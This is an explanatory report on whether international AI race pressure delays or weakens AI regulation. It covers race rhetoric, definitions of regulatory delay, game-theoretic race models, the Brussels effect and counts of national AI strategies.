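# Does the AI race between nations delay regulation? Theory, national AI strategies, public opinion and country cases

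## The claim and how it could be tested

AI regulation means binding rules on the companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence, such as a duty to test a system before release or a ban on certain uses. Since about 2017, politicians and company leaders have described AI as a race between nations, chiefly the United States and China. A common claim is that governments delay or soften AI rules because they fear another country will get ahead.

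Race pressure is a government's fear that it will lose power, wealth or security if another country gets ahead in AI. Many governments voice this fear, and AI rules have often come late. It is harder to establish whether the fear causes the delay, because the same governments also face lobbyists, elections and unfinished technical work, which can delay rules too.

### The race idea since 2017

In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The article also warned against the "arms race" story.

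Companies soon used the idea to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated talk of an AI race as a risk separate from the risk of an actual race. Either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, argued that once people believe a rival team is about to overrun them, they treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them, so the talk alone could do harm.

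After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some officials in the Biden administration came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most mental work) might arrive soon and give the first country to have it a lasting advantage over all others. The Trump administration put less weight on AGI but still treated AI as a race, and in July 2025 it published an action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as a sign of how widely the idea of an AI race has spread.

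In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West was telling the strong version of the AI race story, a sprint to superintelligence and then permanent dominance. He wrote that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In passages reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he added that people in the West increasingly use it to justify policies that favour AI companies. He also argued that leaders who find superintelligence fanciful may still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and that this wish can justify some of the same actions.

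Chinese documents partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI. But China's latest five-year plan includes exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Transformer's article also rests largely on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view. Still, a fictional race could delay regulation as much as a real one if leaders believe in it.

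### Two forms of the claim

People often confuse the descriptive claim that race pressure delays or weakens AI rules with the normative claim that it should.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read case for racing. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can slow down at the dangerous moment, use part of the lead for safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China does not attack first, China then accepts American terms or loses a conflict with bearable damage, and Washington wants to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. In any case, Aschenbrenner's argument is for staying ahead, so it supports holding back rules only if they would make the country lose its lead.

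One can accept the descriptive form of the claim and reject the normative one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), for example, calls the surrender of safety oversight for the sake of the race a "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues against it. Conversely, someone may urge a government to race because it is not racing yet. Legislative records can therefore be used to test only the descriptive form, which concerns what governments do under race pressure.

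### Three links

Race pressure can delay a rule only if a country's leaders believe that there is a race and that the rule would slow their own side. They must also act later or more weakly than they otherwise would because of these beliefs.

Evidence for belief in a race comes from speeches, national strategies, hearings and budgets, and talk is the weakest of it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. A politician who believes this has reason to mention China whether or not he thinks there is a race. Decisions that require a government to give something up are stronger evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has let Nvidia's powerful H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that fears losing. David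 Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, would dispute the inference, because to him winning means that the world, including Chinese AI systems, runs on American technology. For smaller countries there is other evidence. Chatham House, a London institute, observes that many states have made it their policy to rise in the international AI rankings.

The belief that rules slow a country down needs separate evidence, such as impact assessments, testimony and the reasons ministers give, because a leader can believe in the race and still want rules. Chesterman (2023) notes in *When to Regulate AI* that China's 2017 plan set 2025 as the target for major AI breakthroughs and also forecast "the initial establishment of AI laws and regulations" for that year. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe a Chinese view of governance and development as two sides of one coin.

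People can also oppose AI rules without having a foreign rival in mind. In 2016, before the idea of an AI race became common, a US government science council argued against broad regulation of AI and for softening rules that would slow innovation, so long as safety and fairness did not suffer. Christina Montgomery of IBM later asked senators for "precision regulation" of particular uses, so as not to hinder innovation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, discusses her testimony together with a theme it labels "AI nationalism", but she did not mention another country when she gave her reason. Researchers who count such statements as race pressure need to check whether the stated reason involves another country.

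The last link, from belief to action, is the hardest to show because it requires guessing what the government would have done without a rival. It helps to check whether the postponement followed news of a rival's advance or ministers had already planned it. If a government also holds back AI rules that have no bearing on the race, such as rules on software that assigns children to schools, the delay probably has another cause.

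An episode from May 2026 contains all three links but doesn't establish what caused the delay. Trump was due to sign an order to set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". If his remark is taken at face value, he believed that the United States was in a race and that the order would slow it down, and he postponed the order for that reason.

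But Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning with the AI industry's concerns, including that China would take the lead. One source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of the trade publication Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives expected at the ceremony could not attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). These explanations may all be true.

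### Delay, weakening and the stages of a rule

A rule passes through several stages, each with its own date. At *proposal*, a government or legislator publishes a draft. At *adoption*, the legislature passes the final text or the responsible official signs it. At *entry into force*, the text becomes law, although its duties may not bind anybody yet. The duties become binding at *application*, which can come years later and at different times for different duties. *Enforcement* begins when a regulator investigates and punishes breaches.

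Regulatory delay means that binding rules come later than planned or not at all. It takes four forms, shown here with invented examples:

- **A bill not introduced.** A minister promises an AI liability bill for the spring session. Spring ends and there is no bill.
- **A bill left to lapse.** The lower house passes a bill on hiring software, the upper house never schedules a vote, and the bill dies at the next election.
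- **An application date moved back.** A law already in force requires hospitals to test diagnostic AI from June. In May, parliament changes the date to June of the following year.
- **Penalties suspended.** The hospitals' duty applies in June as planned, but the regulator announces that it will fine nobody for two years.

A rule can also be weakened without being delayed. Suppose the hospital law applies on time but exempts most hospitals, because it covers only those with more than 500 beds, while the first draft covered all of them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes this kind of change when it accuses AI developers of using an arms race as a pretext to discard the strict risk thresholds of the nuclear age. A single amendment can both delay and weaken a rule, but the two need to be measured separately because a government may well accept one to avoid the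 other.

By these definitions, the May 2026 episode is not regulatory delay, because the order bound no company and its draft explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. The episode is still evidence of how leaders reason. It also shows that judgments about delay depend heavily on when they are made. On 22 May, Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) described the postponement as indefinite, but the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, ending a twelve-day wait. Determining whether the order had also been weakened would require comparing the two texts.

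The choice of date matters even more for laws. Imagine that country A proposes an AI law in 2021, adopts it in 2024 and plans to apply it in 2026, then moves that date to 2028. Country B proposes its law in 2023, adopts it in 2025 and applies it in 2026. A is ahead by date of proposal or adoption but two years behind by date of application, and only A has a delay on its record. Country C never promised a law, so it has no date to miss. A simple count of postponements will therefore make early regulators look like the ones that delay most. Any comparison could misjudge the European Union in this way, because it postponed the main duties of its AI Act after adopting it.

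### Rival explanations

Five other causes can delay a rule: technical standards that are not ready, domestic lobbying, a change of government, foreign trade pressure, and real uncertainty about what to regulate. A case supports the claim about race pressure only to the extent that these causes do not explain the delay equally well.

Missing standards are the easiest explanation to check. A law may require an AI system to be accurate but leave a standards body to specify how companies should measure accuracy. If the standard is late, companies cannot know whether they comply, and a government might postpone the requirement without considering competition with China. If this explains the delay, the new deadline should follow the standards body's timetable.

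The effect of lobbying is much harder to separate from that of race pressure, because lobbyists use the race as an argument. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, OpenAI's 2025 submission on the federal action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. Race pressure contributes to delay, through lobbying, if such arguments frighten legislators into delaying, but not if legislators are thinking of donors and using China as an excuse. One useful check is whether the same officials follow the race argument when it goes against the companies' interests, for instance by restricting chip sales.

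A change of government has a clear date, which can be compared with the timing of a policy change. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks later said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. But the release can hardly have prompted a decision made the same day. The change of president explains the timing better, though older fears of China may also have played a part.

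Trade pressure from another country can delay regulation. Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to adopt its own deregulatory stance. A government that gives in to such pressure may be worried about its exports rather than its place in any race. But the country applying the pressure may be motivated by the race, so the race can indirectly delay a rule in a country that is hardly competing.

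Genuine uncertainty about a technology's harms may also delay regulation. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, a government can still control it but knows too little about its harms to regulate it well. Later the harms are clear, but the technology is so widely embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman gives the example of the motor car. A Royal Commission studied its dangers in 1906 and thought the main one was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts to cut them meet economic and political resistance. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes fast, works opaquely and spreads across many sectors at once.

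A government caught in the dilemma and a government under race pressure may both delay regulation. Chesterman writes that no major jurisdiction had backed a ban on general AI research, both because the threat did not seem immediate and because a ban might only drive the research elsewhere. To support the second reason, he cites the 2001 US limits on stem cell research, after which American scientists in the field fell behind their foreign counterparts.

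However, the two motives should lead governments to act differently while they delay. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible and reversible. A government that delays because it does not know enough has good reason to gather information, through reporting duties or test programmes, and to write review dates into its laws. A government that fears losing time to a rival may resist even these measures. Uncertainty is therefore a poor explanation for Trump's decision in May 2026 to put off the order, which would have given the government an early look at new models without imposing any obligations.

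## What game models predict about rival governments

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how a rival might change a government's decision. A modeller specifies what each side wants and can do, then works out each side's best choice with and without a rival. Most of the models below are about companies or research teams, so only some of their findings apply to governments.

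### A game between two governments

This example uses made-up numbers. Two governments must each decide whether to adopt an AI safety rule now or wait. The table shows one government's payoffs, where higher numbers are better. The other government faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival rules now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule now** | 3 | 1 |
| **Wait** | 4 | 2 |

If both countries regulate, both get safer AI and neither falls behind. If both wait, neither falls behind, but both run more risk. If only one regulates, its companies slow down and the other country pulls ahead.

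If a government expects its rival to regulate, it gets 4 by waiting and 3 by regulating. If it expects the rival to wait, it gets 2 by waiting and 1 by regulating. Waiting is better either way (it *dominates*, in game theory terms), so both governments wait and get 2, although each would get 3 if both regulated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a government that believes its rival's promise to regulate still gains by waiting. An enforceable agreement could solve it, since a penalty of more than 1 for waiting would make regulating the better choice whatever the rival does.

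The payoff for pulling ahead might be 2.5 instead of 4, because rushed AI could cause a disaster that would hurt the leading country too. A government that expects its rival to wait still waits, because it gets 2 instead of 1. But a government that expects its rival to regulate now also regulates, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If p is the probability that the rival regulates, the average payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p for regulating and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p for waiting. Regulating is therefore better when p is above 2/3.

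The two governments' interests no longer conflict. Both now want to regulate together, and each holds back only if it doubts that the other will regulate. A government waits if it thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of regulating, but regulates if it puts that chance at 70 percent.

Two governments may both wait to regulate in either the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game, so an observer who sees them wait cannot tell which game they are playing. The observer can learn more from how a government reacts to news that its rival has adopted a rule. It keeps waiting in the prisoner's dilemma but adopts a rule too in the trust game.

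### How close the rivals are, and whether they know it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

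A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but a disaster becomes more likely if it wins. The model's solution is the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

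Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give a disaster risk of 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Lowering enmity can greatly reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams with the same lack of information take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

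Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent for two teams and from 80 to 83 percent for five. A leader can be careful if it sees that the second team is far behind, but cuts safety to stay in front if the second team is close. Teams with no information have to choose one safety level without knowing whether a little extra risk would change the result.

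If "safety" means the strictness of a country's rules, the model predicts the weakest rules when several hostile powers are close together in the race and know it. The model doesn't include time, so it predicts weaker rules but doesn't distinguish them from late ones. Its teams also set their own safety levels, with no government above them.

### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a race needs outside rules. In their model, developers advance through a series of steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Safe developers give up part of their payoff for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. A third group starts safely and then copies what its opponent did in the previous step. Developers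 tend to imitate whoever is doing well, as in models of evolution, rather than calculate a best strategy.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everybody is unsafe, each earns 1.5 times as much per step but keeps it only if no setback occurs. The group is therefore better off being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 78 percent.

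When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers face a dilemma because the group would do better if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. A rule that enforces safety helps here. Above 78 percent, developers are careful anyway and a rule adds nothing. Below 33 percent, everyone does better by moving fast, and a rule that slows developers down makes them worse off. With more competitors, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks, until even a very high risk no longer makes developers voluntarily careful.

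In a long race, the steady benefits matter more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do well. If setbacks are fairly unlikely, developers may instead be more cautious than is best for the group, and closer monitoring adds to this excess caution. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in that case.

That conclusion depends on whose welfare one counts. The model averages the racers' payoffs, and even its versions with shared setbacks spread the harm only among the racers. A government also has to consider patients, workers and voters outside the race, so a rule that "backfires" in the model might still be good for a country.

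Race pressure depends partly on how soon leaders expect AGI, and they disagree about this. A government that expects it within a few years sees a short race with an enormous prize. One that treats AI as an ordinary technology expects benefits along the way and has less reason to cut corners. However, expecting AGI soon does not always lead to fewer rules. In 2023 the Biden administration, some of whose officials thought AGI might be near, ordered developers to share safety test results with the government.

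### Racing until somebody stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Each firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and stays the same or rises as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep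 earning profits from the technology they have built.

A firm continues for another month as long as the percentage by which that month's progress would raise its profits from then on exceeds the chance that the month ends in disaster and the firm loses everything. A firm that already earns a lot and can add only a little therefore has good reason to stop early.

In their model of competition, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress either raises the proportional gain from a firm's own progress or leaves it unchanged.

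In this example with invented numbers, t is the firm's own technology and r is its rival's, both in years of development. The proportional gain is (0.12 + 0.08·r/3)/(1 + t) a year, and the hazard is 0.02 + 0.01t a year.

A lone developer has no rival, so r is 0. At t = 2 its gain is 0.12/3, or 4 percent, and the hazard is also 4 percent, so it stops. Two rivals who are level at t = 2 each have a gain of about 5.8 percent against the same 4 percent hazard, so they have reason to continue. At t = 3 the gain has fallen to 0.20/4, or 5 percent, and the hazard has risen to 5 percent, so the rivals stop there at the latest. The total disaster risk is about 6 percent for the lone developer and up to 10 percent for the rivals.

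If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier, the level that the more advanced firm reaches, ends up between these two points in every equilibrium. It does not pass 3 because a firm can safely stop there. Its rival will see it stop, find that going on alone is no longer worthwhile, and stop too. A firm would also stop at 3 if it always wrongly believed that its rival was just about to stop. The frontier reaches at least 2 because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from progress as a firm without a competitor, so it will not stop earlier.

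The firms cannot simply agree to stop together at 2.5, because each would gain by continuing after the other stopped. Either both go to 3, or one stops early and the other continues alone to a point below 3. If one firm in the example stopped at 1, the other would continue to about 2.4.

Things get worse when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Whoever stops first falls behind for a while and is still exposed to disaster from the rival's continuing work. If news is slow enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which they stop also exist. In one of the paper's numerical examples, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average. If news is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually. Each would rather stop second,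 so they may overshoot the upper bound, but the overshoot shrinks as the delay does.

Low trust does more damage than slow monitoring. Each firm may fear that its rival is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this fear in a situation so dangerous that each firm would want to stop at once if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop at once and another in which both race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If the odds that a rival is rational are ten times the threshold for high trust, the probability that they do so is at most 1 percent.

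Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help when trust is limited, because a firm also loses less by waiting for proof. In the paper's example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three periods on average, both firms can still stop at once. If it takes one period, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither ever stops. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would follow quickly.

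Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the race generally became more dangerous when teams knew how close their rivals were. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. Governments may therefore want to share evidence of restraint without revealing their progress, though inspectors who verify restraint will often see progress too.

The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that it may also apply to nation states, for example to competition between the United States and China. Most AI rules let development continue, though more slowly and perhaps with less danger. Firms in the model don't have that option when they decide whether to stop. Governments can also repeal or suspend a rule, whereas the firms cannot resume after stopping. If they could, Fudenberg and Koh write, the upper bound would no longer hold, and the threat of resuming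 could sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop.

The results also change if the danger remains after development ends. Firms then face the existing risk whether they stop or not, so only the risk's rate of growth restrains them. A severe but constant risk cannot end the race, and a higher background risk prolongs it because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

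*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) directly models two governments. Each chooses whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. The paper argues that whether racing is in each state's interest regardless of what the other does depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium often say that it is, as in the first version of the two-government game.

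Without a loss of control, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so if the advantage is 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C, which may be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from expert surveys. A pausing state is slower, but its win carries no risk of catastrophe.

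For two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does, as in the trust game. A state pauses regardless of the other's choice only if C is above 8.9, which means it considers a catastrophe at least about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

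The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up is then less likely to decide the race.

A clear lead gives the two states different incentives. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 percent of races in which both made the same choice, it pauses even if its rival races. The trailing state keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives a country room to slow down, but it doesn't show that the other country would slow down too.

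In this model, one state eventually wins the race and collects the prize even when both pause. Pausing therefore resembles following a strict safety rule more than accepting a ban, which makes the model more relevant to regulation but less relevant to the moratorium in the paper's title. A state would have more to lose by pausing if it had to give up superintelligence altogether.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters and polls, Biden's 2023 executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about what governments will give up, because none of these measures stopped anyone from developing AI, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order. Two of the researchers are affiliated with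 the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The paper acknowledges that the states in its model move only once and behave like single rational actors. Real policy comes from many people with aims of their own. An American president, for example, has to think about the next election and may make short-term choices that go against the country's long-term interest.

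### Rivalry that brings rules sooner

In all these models, safety is a handicap in the race. But if rules can also help a country compete, rivalry may lead governments to adopt them sooner. Smuha (2021) argued in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that the race to develop AI was setting off a second race to regulate it.

Smuha starts from a 1956 theory by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which towns attract residents through their local policies. Countries might similarly compete for companies and skilled workers by trying out different rules. In a race to the top, they discover rules that protect people well without giving up the benefits of AI. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules in turn to avoid being at a disadvantage, leaving people with too little protection.

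For a race to the top, governments must be able to set their own rules, learn how well other countries' rules work and change their own quickly. Companies and workers must be able to move cheaply, and one country's rules must not do much harm elsewhere. Smuha doubts that AI meets these conditions. Factories and data infrastructure are expensive to move, and immigration laws make it hard for staff to follow.

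High moving costs should also slow a race to the bottom, because they make a company's threat to leave less believable. But governments can feel pressure to race even if no company can move. An American official may worry about a Chinese developer's progress without expecting any American developer to relocate to China.

Smuha's case for regulating early rests on a first-mover advantage, which works in steps:

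1. Country A adopts requirements for AI systems, and its own companies learn to meet them.
2. Companies from country B that sell in A have to meet them too.
3. These exporters now bear a cost that competitors who sell only in B do not.
4. To remove this disadvantage, they lobby B's government for similar requirements.
5. B adopts them. Its remaining companies now have to adapt, while A's companies did so long ago.

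Here the fear of falling behind is a reason for A to hurry. Trust may be another, since customers who distrust AI may not buy it. Smuha cites a Capgemini survey in which consumers said they were more loyal to companies with ethical AI and willing to spend more with them, though what people say in surveys may not match what they buy.

The spread of rules from a large market is better known as the Brussels effect, a term Bradford (2012) used in *The Brussels Effect* for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world on its own. The effect works through markets, so the EU doesn't need other governments to agree and doesn't have to threaten sanctions, as Columbia Law School's summary of the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, explains. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find one product for the whole world cheaper than a separate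 version for Europe.

The effect depends on five conditions. The market must be large, and the regulator must be competent and want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for companies to follow different rules in different places. AI often doesn't meet this last condition, because a developer can switch off a feature in Europe and leave it on elsewhere.

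Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Writing before the EU had adopted its AI Act, they thought both were likely for parts of it. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that some EU policymakers spoke of a race to regulate AI, but it predicts only a limited Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* also argues that the theory of a Brussels effect may overestimate the Act's influence abroad.

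Countries can seek a similar advantage in technical standards bodies. If an international standard matches what a country's companies already do, only their foreign competitors have to adapt. Smuha describes how the United States and China competed to lead a new AI committee under two international standards organisations. Even voluntary standards mattered because they could affect the companies' position in the market.

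A government that trails in AI may gain the most from setting rules or standards first. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* attributes this motive to the EU and, to a lesser extent, to China, which introduced binding rules for some AI services early. If so, race pressure would lead trailing countries to regulate earlier and the leading country to regulate later. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if every government feared that regulating would make it lose the race.

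Smuha offered little evidence for a race to regulate. When she wrote, Japan, Canada, Singapore and several others had published ethics guidelines or drafts, but these were not binding. Only the EU had promised binding legislation on AI. Countries that race to publish guidelines may still put off passing laws.

Companies in country B can also ask their government to press A to drop its rules, instead of asking it to copy them as in step 4. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish research institute PISM, attributes the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act to pressure from the United States and American technology companies. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further changes to EU digital rules. In such cases influence runs from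 B to A, the reverse of Smuha's mechanism.

The expected gain from regulating first can also shrink. Sinha (2026) writes in *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* that the EU's confidence in the Brussels effect "has evaporated". Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) names the fear of missing out on AI as a major reason the European Commission is retreating from the role of global rule-setter. If so, rivalry first gave the EU a reason to regulate quickly, then a reason to hold back once it lost confidence that other countries would follow.

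### The size of the pressure

The models cannot show how strong race pressure is on any real government. The prediction of the two-government game depends on whether pulling ahead is worth 4 or 2.5, and that of the moratorium model depends largely on C. No cabinet publishes these numbers, and ministers in the same government would probably disagree about them. Han and colleagues used a theoretical model partly because data on the AI race were hard to get.

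Inferring a government's payoffs from its behaviour is circular, because if a government waits, a modeller can always choose payoffs that make waiting the best choice. Some of these payoffs don't depend on a rival. A government that finds a rule too expensive or too unpopular gets 2 from waiting and 1 from adopting the rule, whatever other governments do. It therefore waits, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would.

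The models suggest that a government in a trust game will become more willing to regulate when a rival does, and that a government that wants to set the standard will hurry when a rival is about to publish its own. If a government responds to neither event, either the temptation to get ahead is very strong or the delay has a domestic cause. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about particular governments, starting with their AI strategies.

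## How national AI strategies spread, and what they say about rules

A national AI strategy is a government document that deals only with AI and covers the whole country. It sets goals, such as more research centres or wider use of AI in public services, but is usually not binding. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published one, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026).

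National AI strategies show what governments hope to gain from AI, and sometimes whether they worry about other countries' progress. They can also include plans for laws. China's 2017 plan, for example, forecast the first AI laws for 2025, a date that can be used to measure any delay.

### The first wave

Canada announced its strategy in March 2017, and China and Finland published theirs later that year. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a report for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, counted 18 strategies by November 2018. It is inconsistent about whether 17 or 18 governments had followed Canada, but its lists total 18 with Canada included. Whether Canada was first depends on what counts as a national strategy. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) describes an earlier study of 12 national strategies, the oldest of which dates from April 2016.

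Half of the 18 governments Dutton covers funded their plans from the start. Australia committed less than $25 million and South Korea nearly $2 billion. The other nine, including China, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, published "guiding documents" that set out aims without funding. Funding sometimes came later, as when China announced a $2 billion AI park for up to 400 companies.

Dutton sorted the strategies' contents into eight policy areas. Getting companies to use AI was the top priority in eight strategies and scientific research in seven. Law had no area of its own, and the closest was "Ethical AI Standards", which covered councils and task forces that would write standards or regulations.

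The United States and Russia were missing from the list because neither had a coordinated strategy, although Dutton noted that both were widely seen as key actors in the "global AI race". So at that stage, having a strategy was a poor indicator of whether a country was racing.

### Three meanings of "second wave"

Since then, writers have used "second wave" or "second generation" for three developments.

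Several early movers have updated their strategies. Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* lists eight governments that published new strategies or action plans between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Radu's list is probably incomplete, because Faveri and Bhasin also include a Canadian update from 2022. They write that newer plans give more weight to computing power, control of data, safety and skilled workers.

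Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia, most of them lower-middle-income countries, adopted their first national AI strategies in 2024. More than half of the strategies adopted that year came from emerging economies, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

The phrase can also refer to sovereign AI projects, which are funded programmes rather than documents. In them, governments back computing, models or data that are meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

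The three developments are different kinds of evidence about race pressure. A government that rewrote its strategy in 2022 may have been reacting to five years of progress elsewhere, while one that published its first strategy in 2024 may only have wanted what most others already had. Sovereign AI projects cost money, so they show more commitment than a document does, though not necessarily a commitment to racing.

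### Counting the strategies

Faveri and Bhasin looked for a national AI strategy in each of 205 states, including non-UN members such as Kosovo and Taiwan. They recorded whether each government had published one, was writing one, had called for one or had none.

A document counted if it was strictly about AI and covered the whole country. This ruled out plans for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service, and digital strategies with a chapter on AI. The title did not matter, so "action plans" and "policy frameworks" could qualify.

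By this definition, 49 countries had a strategy at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025. Another 30 were writing one, and five governments had called for one. The appendix instead lists 93 countries with a strategy and 32 with one in progress.

Other counts differ more. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an earlier edition of Stanford's survey, used a similar definition but found only "more than 30" countries and regions that had followed Canada by December 2020. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries by mid-2025. Sources also disagree about individual countries. Chatham House discusses a Vietnamese AI strategy from 2021, whereas Faveri and Bhasin list Vietnam's as still in progress.

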